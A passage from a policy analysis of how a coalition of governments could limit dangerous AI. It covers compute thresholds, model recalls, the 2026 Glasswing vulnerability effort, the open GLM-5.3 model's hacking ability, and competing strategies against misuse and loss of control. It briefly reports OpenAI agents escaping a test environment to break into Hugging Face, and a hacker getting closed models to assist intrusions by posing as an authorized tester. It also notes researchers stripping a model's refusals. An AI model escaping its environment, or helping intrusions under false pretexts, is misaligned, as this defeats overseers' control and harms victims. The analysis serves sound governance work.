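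How much this matters depends on the coalition's purpose. If rivals agree to halt AI development, each must be confident that the other has not kept a forbidden model, so Barnett's objection is close to decisive. An alliance that only wants to keep a hacking tool away from criminals doesn't need proof of deletion. Its developers can keep the model if they guard it well, although a single theft would undo the control.

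Rules for hosts are more likely to work against large operations than against a single user. A novice who wants help with a pathogen needs one copy of a model and a few chips, while someone who wants to automate AI research or run thousands of hacking agents at once may need far more computing power. Barnett accepts that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs on a large amount of compute, only large clusters could run it that way, and a monitoring regime would already cover them. Automated research still worries him most, because a model that discovers better training methods would lower the compute needed for its successors and weaken every threshold the coalition has set.

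His argument also applies less to today's world than to the one he wants governments to create. No government currently bans large training runs, and companies have already built Mythos 5 and Astra. For models that already exist, the coalition can use only controls that apply after training.

### Models that nobody can recall

Neither kind of control works after a developer has published a model's parameters. A capability test can show that an open-weight model is dangerous, but by then people have downloaded it and can run it without anyone's permission. If the Commission ordered a recall, the provider could take the file off its own website, but the copies on other people's machines would remain. The June directive worked because Anthropic could turn its models off, which the developer of GLM-5.2 cannot do for copies people have already downloaded.

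Safeguards don't help much either, since anyone with the parameters can modify the model or run it without the developer's filters. Barnett sees slightly more hope when a developer has shared the parameters with only a limited group. Authorities might then intervene before the parameters spread, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

The test therefore has to be finished before the developer publishes the model. Every member with capable developers must apply the same rule, because a model published by one developer is available to everyone. This would restrict most states less than a ban on training, since they could still build and sell models. The burden would be heavier for China, whose companies publish most of the leading open models. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased systems that governments may regard as national assets.

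US policy has lately moved away from such a rule. The Biden administration created an export-control category for AI model weights in January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the regulation containing that category. The November regulation that tightened access to chips also deleted the category, as Morrison Foerster notes.

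## What defenses can be built in the time that remains, and what happened in 2026?

A coalition cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, but it can prepare so that attacks using the model fail or do less damage. Most of that preparation has to happen before the download. The software industry tried this in 2026. In April, selected companies gained access to a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, and less than five months later anyone could download one that was nearly as good. By October, the participants had counted more than 130,000 software flaws and about 9,300 patches.

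### Lengthening the buffer at both ends

Toner's adaptation buffer can start as soon as people see a dangerous capability coming, before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. If testers see a capability coming six months before any model has it, and open models match the first such model five months after it appears, defenders have 11 months to adapt.

Toner would make the buffer last longer by delaying wide access to new capabilities. She supports the current pattern, in which developers keep their best models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She would also make the buffer start sooner by forecasting specific capabilities earlier. AI companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. Toner judged that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens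 had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to that point.

A warning that comes a month earlier gives defenders as much extra time as a month of delay, without taking anything away from users. But a warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

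### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues sort defenses by where they interrupt an attack. Avoidance makes an attack harder or costlier to attempt, defense prevents the attempt from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. One of their examples is a terrorist group using AI to attack critical infrastructure. They don't work through a biological attack, but Toner's biosecurity suggestions fit the same scheme.

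| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Release of an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | States cooperate to detect and prosecute attackers | Companies that make DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences |
| Defend | Operators use AI to find and patch flaws first | A broad vaccine gives people immunity in advance |
| Remedy | Hospitals have backup power, and engineers have practiced restarting the grid | Health agencies spot the outbreak early, hand out stored protective equipment and scale up treatments |

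Because the effects of avoidance, defense and remedy multiply, together they can greatly reduce expected damage even if none of them is close to perfect. If avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defense blocks 80% of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed, expected damage falls to 5% of what it would have been (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5).

These measures also work whether the attacker trained the model cheaply, stole it or downloaded it. A coalition has to revise them when models gain new abilities, but not each time training gets cheaper.

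### Defenses that take longer than the buffer

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Developers can write and distribute an urgent software patch well within that time. Many other defenses take longer. Covid-19 vaccines arrived faster than any before them, yet Britain authorized its first one almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Factories then had to produce billions of doses.

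Computer hardware is slow to replace too. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that chips with a security flaw can stay in service for decades, so defenders mostly have to rely on workarounds. Security staff are another constraint. A hospital or water utility can offer them higher pay, but training new specialists may take years.

The coalition therefore has to start on the defenses that take longest to build before anyone can describe the exact threat, which favors general measures. A stock of good masks protects against an airborne virus no matter which AI model helped design it, and a backup generator keeps a hospital running no matter what brought down the grid.

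Ee and Kraprayoon use China's experience of Covid-19 to show how a government can waste a buffer. Lockdowns kept the virus largely out of the country for about two years. But Chinese vaccines were less potent than Western mRNA ones, and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, a large wave of deaths followed.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos #2*. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in open-source code that experts considered secure, according to ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*.

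Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, under a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

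Six weeks later, Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. According to Aspen Digital, a policy group, the scan produced 23,019 possible flaws, and checks confirmed 1,587 of them as real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of these to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had patched 75 by 22 May.

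Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted in Openwall (2026), also counted less serious flaws. On the same day, it listed 97 patches and 1,596 reports to 281 projects. On either count, most of the flaws maintainers knew about were still unpatched.

The numbers in May were low partly because many of the reports were only weeks old. Anthropic explains that a finder conventionally gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing a flaw. But some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough.

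### An open model comes close

On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it withheld the parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By 2 September people had downloaded the full model about 94,000 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, about 441,000 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

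Anthropic then compared the open model GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on attacks against V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference could easily be chance. Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities.

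Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to make open ones look dangerous. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also found that GLM-5.3 could build serious attacks. Its researchers gave the model a released version of the Firefox browser and the changes that Mozilla's programmers had since made to the public code. According to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model worked out which changes were security fixes, chose flaws that users' browsers still had, and combined them into an attack. If someone visited a prepared web page, the attacker could read files on that person's computer.

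The attack worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each version took the model 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. Firefox isolates the code that displays web pages from the rest of the computer, so the published fixes alone were not enough. To break out, the model had to rediscover an unpublished flaw each time. Mozilla closed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it. Epoch spent about $100,000 trying to build a similar attack on Chrome and failed, though a stronger model might succeed.

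The Firefox test shows that patching can itself help attackers. Open-source developers publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can read the fix to learn where the flaw is. Epoch therefore urges developers to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering the update. It also advises against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

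### What caused the October surge?

Five major security incidents became public between 16 and 23 October, and commentators called the month "Black October". The security firm Hacktron lists them in *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Four involved flaws in widely used software: the programming language PHP, Google's Brotli decoder, Plex Media Server and the development platform GitLab. The fifth involved compromised keys at eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

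Defenders found the flaws first in the PHP case, the best documented of the five. The security company Calif built working attacks in early August, partly with advanced AI tools that OpenAI provided under a program for securing open-source software. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that researchers had noticed some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the same flaws independently, also using AI.

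Attackers moved before defenders were ready. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, details leaked before PHP's developers had released a patch, and volunteers were doing much of the repair work. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official announcement, and does not know how the attacker got the details. The internet company Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and the count soon reached millions. The British government took down 32 online services, mostly as a precaution.

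Few of these attempts are known to have succeeded. The main exception is a campaign against 24 firewalls in four countries. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organization affiliated with the US government. Investigators found signs that the attackers had used AI-assisted tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. Hacktron also found that leading closed models could adapt the PHP attack to a new target within hours, while the open models it tested failed.

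Both sides therefore contributed to the surge, as defenders used AI to find old flaws and attackers rushed to exploit them once the details were public. There is no public evidence that criminals using GLM-5.3 started it. In the Plex incident, attackers didn't need to discover a new flaw. In October they were still breaking into servers whose owners had not installed the patches Plex released in early August.

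### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, several people warned of severe harm if others got it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and thought the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Mowshowitz predicted chaos. Marcus guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that the danger was probably smaller than reported, but he still wanted governments to oversee such releases.

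Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, was more skeptical still in the autumn. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the feared level of capability, but that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought that if Mythos had leaked in April, the leak would have accelerated the hacking already happening, but the world would have been "more or less fine".

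Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, after the surge, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it. He now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for that. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new period of instability in reasonable terms. But he notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A criminal with Epoch's Firefox attack would still have to get people to visit the prepared page.

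Lambert infers what an April release would have done from what a late August release did, but by late August defenders had been using Mythos to find and patch flaws for more than four months. The world was therefore somewhat safer when GLM-5.3 came out, though it is hard to say how much safer, because most of the known flaws were still unpatched. Two months is also a short time for attackers to learn to use a new tool, and some successful break-ins stay hidden for longer.

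Those who predicted a disaster cannot point to one either. The confirmed damage from the October software flaws includes hijacked firewalls and Plex servers used to mine cryptocurrency. Public infrastructure had no long outages. So far the evidence fits Lambert's acceleration better than a sudden catastrophe, but it comes from a world that had a buffer.

### Fixing flaws is now harder than finding them

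Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded in May that progress in software security now depended mainly on how quickly people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how quickly they could find them. Later counts of Anthropic's own open-source scanning support this, with September figures in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and November figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

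| Date | Anthropic's findings | Recorded fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 9 November | 37,966 | 217 |

In the two months to November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes. The reports from May were well over 90 days old by then, so timing no longer explains the gap between findings and fixes.

Slow maintainers only partly explain the low number of patches. VulnCheck counts about 1,650 duplicates among the findings. The maintainers of curl, a tool that transfers data between computers, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also made only 19% of the findings public by November, and a maintainer cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported. The record may also miss some fixes, since Anthropic did not update it from May until early September. In *Anthropic's Project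 Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and criticized the company for withholding details.

Companies that scanned their own software did better, reporting 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. They can assign paid staff to their own code, whereas many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the total, including Anthropic's own verified findings, at over 135,000 flaws and 9,300 patches, a patch rate of about 7%. The data come from only 33 organizations, so the real numbers are probably larger.

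For a coalition, this limits what a longer delay can achieve. Suppose a software project's maintainers can fix 20 flaws a week. In 20 weeks they fix 400, whether a model has found 1,000 flaws or 100,000. Four more weeks would allow 80 more fixes, while doubling the number of maintainers would allow 400 more. Better discovery helps only if it shows them which 400 to fix first. Seen this way, Anthropic's initial commitments were lopsided, with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in cash for open-source security, although partners can also use a model to write and test fixes.

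Organizations have to test a patch before installing it, because a bad update can be as disruptive as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike shut down systems at airports around the world. Older software may have no official fix. According to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026), PHP's developers released full updates only for recent versions, and many users had to rebuild the software packages that contained PHP.

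These delays give attackers a long time to exploit flaws. Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers begin exploiting a flaw less than a day after its disclosure, on average. Organizations take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully resolve flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited.

In response, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says that different AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for three months. That reasoning is sound if attackers also have good models, but the shorter deadline adds pressure on maintainers who were already asking for fewer reports. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical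 infrastructure, where fixes are hardest to install.

### Who gets access

Anthropic widened access to Mythos in stages. It began with roughly 50 partners, and in June *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more. The new organizations were in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In October Anthropic replaced Project Glasswing with a three-tier program, described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Security teams and open-source maintainers can apply for the most basic tier. The least restricted tier is for testing systems such as power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member.

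Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access alone does little to help the weakest defenders. A water utility may have nobody who can run such a model or judge its output. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for finished tools that suit those defenders, and send engineers to install them. The US health research agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospital systems. A coalition could share such tools among its members, and the promise of them might persuade more states to join.

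States outside the first group are also concerned that they could lose any access they gain. India sought access to Mythos for its critical infrastructure, and an opinion article, The Indian Express' *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, warned that the United States could withdraw it at any time for foreign policy reasons. The June order against Anthropic's models showed that this can happen, and according to Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #4*, it even cut off the US National Security Agency.

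The article recommended open models instead, which can help defenders when closed models refuse their requests. In July, Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment. Safeguards on closed models blocked its requests because analyzing an attack looks much like preparing one, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, Aspen Digital reports.

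Safeguards also fail to stop some attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a not very skilled hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He claimed to be running authorized security tests, and the models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos on a desktop computer, and should focus on strengthening security.

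If a coalition's members keep such models unpublished, attackers have to wait longer for them, but so do defenders in countries without access. The coalition can reduce the harm to those defenders by fixing shared software, since a patch to PHP protects servers in non-member states too. It would have to help outsiders separately with software that only they use.

### When a buffer is not enough

Toner concedes that her approach could fail. The buffer might be too short, or critical infrastructure might be too hard to overhaul. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If AI advances so fast that several new threats emerge within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she is pessimistic about our chances.

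A buffer also doesn't protect against an AI system that escapes human control, a risk that Toner sets aside. That danger begins with the first developer, so keeping the model away from everyone else doesn't delay it. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a small example, since the agents involved belonged to one of the leading companies.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one form of lost control, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI. Their suggestions include limits on automation in high-stakes fields, human approval of major decisions, and powers to remove a harmful system from its role. These measures depend on people noticing the problem while they can still overrule the system, and a superintelligence that resisted might not give them that chance.

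## Which combinations do analysts favor, and what timelines do they assume?

Analysts who mainly fear losing control of AI want a coalition to stop or slow the most powerful systems. Those who mainly fear misuse would rather briefly delay the spread of dangerous models and prepare for attacks. A third group would let leading developers continue while governments keep chips and models away from others.

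Few of these authors directly compare all four responses: recruitment, thresholds, controls on models and defenses. MIRI's team comes closest, because it answers objections from people who prefer other plans. For the rest, a ranking has to be based on how much weight each author gives each response.

### Stopping or slowing everyone

Scher and colleagues put low compute thresholds and recruitment first, because neither works without the other. Strict limits on American and Chinese companies alone would leave a third country free to build superintelligence, and members of even a worldwide coalition could build it if the limits were loose. Scher and colleagues also propose banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They give deployment controls a small role, because they want to halt development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, and they rank defenses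 last.

Their best argument is that a mistake would be permanent. They cite experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Waiting also makes a halt harder, because chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities.

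The research ban is meant to guard against sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady progress. If efficiency improved steadily by 3x a year, the coalition could see its limits weakening and respond, but a discovery as large as the transformer could come with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Sanderson and colleagues used a higher estimate, a factor of 20 to 50.

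The team cites independent forecasts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Systems far beyond human ability might follow within months or a few years. The halt could last decades and would end only after researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The team thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

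The plan therefore has to start soon and last a long time, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist. They would let countries keep their chips so that people could keep using today's AI. They accept the risk that a country that left the agreement might be able to start a dangerous project quickly. If countries instead destroyed all AI chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

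Barnett, a co-author of the draft agreement, has a weaker proposal that would keep the option of restricting training open for governments that are not ready to do it. They would find existing AI chips, require new chips to prove their location in order to work, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. They would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their large data centers are.

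Barnett lists 15 developments that could take the option away. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. Only four are reversible, and three of those are political, such as lobbying by AI companies or a government's refusal to admit inspectors. This is a good reason to start with hardware, because a later government could decide to admit inspectors but would struggle to collect chips that had already spread around the world.

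Barnett's recommendations prepare for two of the four responses, thresholds and recruitment. He also wants companies to report their models' capabilities, but he does not recommend any program of defenses. He gives no date for the danger, but warns that catastrophically dangerous models could come soon and that governments may not recognize the point of no return until they have passed it. His measures would cost relatively little today, but none of them slows algorithmic progress, which he lists among the nearly irreversible developments. Governments could therefore adopt them all now and still find in a few years that tracking large clusters was no longer enough.

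How much of this is possible depends on political will, and *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts its options by how much of it exists. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Each plan gives safety researchers a different amount of time.

- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI abilities.
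- Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and developers use it for safety.
- Under Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps crudely.
- Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support and limited computing power.

Scher and colleagues expect six months from a US pause alone, which would fit Plan C, and a couple of years from a US–China pause, which would fit Plan B. Plan A needs much more time. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a coalition can keep an outsider ten years behind only if it starts with about 59,000 times the outsider's compute. If the coalition could hold the improvement to 1.5x a year, it would need only 58 times as much. So a ten-year plan probably requires nearly every country with many chips to join, as well as some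 limit on research.

MIRI's halt and Plan A would need a similar coalition, but Plan A would let developers continue slowly so that safety researchers could study stronger systems and get help from them. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is safe, because the first systems as capable as people may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones may already be beyond control. Plan A is better if AI systems can do trustworthy safety research before they become too dangerous to run, but otherwise it only delays the disaster.

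### Letting the leaders continue

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary halt because they don't expect military powers to keep to it. Armed forces want the hacking abilities that would trigger such a halt, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also reject a US crash program to build superintelligence first, because China could see the facility by satellite and would have strong reasons to attack it before the program succeeded.

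*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the great powers deter each other through what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Suppose an American company begins a project to automate AI research and leap far ahead of China. Chinese intelligence learns of the project, and hackers quietly corrupt the training run. If that fails, China might openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, or in an extreme case bomb the building. If American leaders expect this response, they have little reason to start the project, and the same threat restrains China.

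Terrorists and small rogue states are harder to deter, so Hendrycks and colleagues would deny them the means to attack. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, developers would protect model parameters from theft, and safeguards would block harmful requests. Of the four responses, controls on who can obtain and use models are therefore the most important to them. They want great powers to cooperate in keeping AI from terrorists but do not propose a ceiling on training. They have less confidence in defenses, because they think attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure.

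They give no date for superintelligence, but they say the standoff is not meant to last for decades. They also value deterrence partly because it needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. This suggests that they are planning for the next several years.

The main weakness of deterrence is that a rival has to find a project before sabotaging it. Today's largest data centers are hard to hide. If cheaper training allowed a small laboratory to build an equally threatening system, intelligence agencies would have to find that laboratory among thousands of ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day verify what smaller projects are doing without revealing secrets, though they call this speculative. Deterrence would also become more dangerous, since a government with poor information might attack a harmless data center.

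MIRI's draft agreement also allows force as a last resort, but its members would first agree on the limits and inspections. Under the deterrence plan, each power decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

Belfield proposes a more formal system of four linked institutions, starting with national regulation. An international agency would check that regulation, the Secure Chips Agreement would reward approved states with chips, and a joint project would bring together the United States, its allies and private companies to develop frontier AI. National regulators would begin by assessing risks before large training runs, and would later require better protection against theft, reports on data center use, and permission to release risky models.

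This package combines thresholds, controls on models, and recruitment. Access to chips gives companies and states a reason to take part. None of the four institutions has defenses as its main purpose. Belfield's thresholds would rise over time so that they keep applying to only a few frontier developers, whereas MIRI would lower its thresholds as training became more efficient.

Belfield's argument for concentrating frontier AI in a joint project rests on the cost of training. He estimates that a training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10^29 operations, which is 200,000 times MIRI's ceiling. It would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could afford that, and Belfield thinks an alliance would use such power more safely and legitimately than one company or country.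 MIRI, by contrast, would track chips to prevent the kind of training run Belfield's alliance would carry out.

Belfield says that the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build. He expects that training runs can keep growing until at least 2030, so he seems to assume that governments can still shape frontier AI into the next decade. If AI systems automate their own development in 2028, only the early steps could be ready by then.

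Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved toward favoring slower AI development over the past year. According to Semafor, he argued in January that powerful AI could be two years away and that democracies had to outpace autocracies while avoiding catastrophe. He supported controls on chip exports to China, safety research and transparency rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he later compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

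In September Amodei called for the industry to gain an extra year or two. According to ANI's report on his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry".

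The order of Amodei's steps implies that he would start with controls on developers and expand the coalition later. But a slowdown of a year or two is longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues think a US pause would gain. If American companies slowed down that much and Chinese companies did not, China would probably take the lead. Amodei's plan therefore depends on Chinese cooperation or a larger American lead.

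### Delaying the spread and preparing for it

Pilz and colleagues argue that oversight should start with the largest developers because they usually discover new dangers first. For example, if a leading company found that its new model could design a dangerous toxin, it would tell the government and keep the model's parameters private. The government would estimate how soon smaller developers will have the same ability, and use that time to tighten controls on laboratory equipment and prepare treatments.

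Companies may not build the necessary defenses on their own, so governments might have to pay for them. Governments might also have to change the law, because a defensive AI system may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person, and one that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages. Pilz and colleagues would accept bans on particular kinds of research if such defenses proved too invasive or if the models were uncontrollable.

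The analysts put controls on leading developers first, then defenses, and keep bans in reserve. They give no dates, but the steps they recommend seem to assume a delay long enough for governments to learn of a danger and respond. In hacking, governments would currently have only months.

Toner gives more weight to defenses and would use restrictions mainly to gain time for them. She objects to nonproliferation as the main strategy against misuse on "any timeframe longer than a couple of years". When she asks people who advocate it, many say they want open releases delayed by only a year or two, which is close to her own view. An advantage of her approach is that defensive work can start without a global agreement. A city can prepare its water system and a hospital can improve its backups whether or not China joins a coalition.

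Toner does not apply this ranking to the most advanced systems. She thinks security features on chips might help the United States and China verify an agreement about those systems. So she could support thresholds or recruitment for frontier AI while rejecting them as a permanent answer to terrorists.

The strongest opposition to restrictions comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They would put defenses far ahead of the other responses and set a high bar for what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order against Anthropic's models met all three criteria, because officials acted on a feared misuse, restricted a company and its customers, and acted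 without Congress.

Kapoor and Narayanan think such measures tend to expand. If a government restricts the leading companies' models, people can turn to open ones, so it has to restrict those too. It may then need to control published research and the movement of researchers. They compare this to earlier US attempts to control encryption software through export rules and a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government gave up most of those restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

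These analysts accept export controls on chips as a modest step, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. But they expect any delay to last a few months at most, because open models follow so quickly. A coalition that relies on restrictions also has only one barrier, and a single discovery that makes training cheaper could break it. Defenses spread across hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers would not all fail at once.

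The weak point of their plan is that it relies on government to carry it out. They acknowledge that building defenses takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is not good at this. They expect restrictions to provide a few months, and they show why better policymaking would be valuable, but not that governments can improve it in that time.

### The packages side by side

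In this table, "inferred" means that the author does not state the timeline. The order of priorities is also an interpretation in most cases.

| Author | Main danger | Priorities among the four responses | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Loss of control of superintelligence | Low thresholds and recruitment together, then controls on models, with defenses last | Automated AI research around 2028–2033, followed by a halt of possibly decades |
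| Barnett | Loss of control and other catastrophes | Preparation for thresholds and recruitment, plus reporting of capabilities | No date, but dangerous models could come soon |
| Greenblatt | Misalignment | Depends on political will, with the widest cooperation under Plan A | Ten years, one to three years, or two to nine months for safety work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Great-power conflict, terrorism and loss of control | Control of access to chips and models, alongside deterrence, and no training ceiling | The next several years (inferred) |
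| Belfield | Misuse and unsafe frontier development | Rising thresholds and controls on developers, then recruitment through chip access | Years or decades to build the institutions |
| Amodei | Misuse, loss of control and autocratic power | Controls on developers, then wider coordination | Powerful AI possibly by 2028, delayed by a year or two |
| Pilz and colleagues | Spread of dangerous capabilities | Oversight of leading developers, then defenses, with bans as a fallback | Long enough for governments to prepare (inferred) |
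| Toner | Misuse | Defenses, supported by a short delay in deployment | A delay of months to a couple of years |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Misuse | Defenses far ahead of everything else | A delay of a few months at most |

The packages agree more on early steps than on later ones. Barnett, Belfield, Amodei, and Pilz and colleagues all want outsiders to learn more about what leading developers are building, and Kapoor and Narayanan also support transparency and auditing. Several authors would track chips. The analysts disagree more about what governments should do when the information is alarming.

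### Disagreements about facts

Analysts disagree about how well a government can control AI by controlling chips. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between training compute and performance on standard tests, and conclude that export controls can greatly limit rogue actors. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes the comparison between chips and uranium. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can replace some hardware. In this view, export controls give governments a limited time to take other measures.

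The correlation is a good reason to use chip controls when the target is frontier AI, but not when the target is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a terrorist group obtain a known pathogen. The critics are therefore more convincing about misuse than about the most advanced systems.

Another factual dispute is about how well defenders can protect their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automatic tools have for years been better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them more effectively because they knew and had better access to their own systems. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize how slowly people install fixes. A power plant may be unable to stop its computers for an update, and the company that wrote its software may no longer exist.

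In 2026, AI helped defenders find flaws, but most of the recorded flaws remained unpatched, which supports parts of both arguments. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as Chrome can resist attack, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. So they mostly agree about which systems are vulnerable but disagree about whether anyone can protect them in time.

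In biology they also disagree about how much a model's advice would help an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues cite AI systems that outperform experts on many virology tests and warn that an engineered pathogen would multiply before anyone had a cure. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skills, all of which governments can monitor. A high score on a written test does not show that a novice could do the laboratory work. But screening DNA orders would be less useful if a skilled attacker could make the DNA without a commercial supplier.

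The speed of AI progress affects all of these judgments. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts that AI could automate AI research within about one to seven years, while Belfield's institutions may take decades to set up. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because organizations take time to adopt it, but they don't assume that misuse will be slow. An attacker can use a new model without waiting for organizations to adopt it.

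### Disagreements about values

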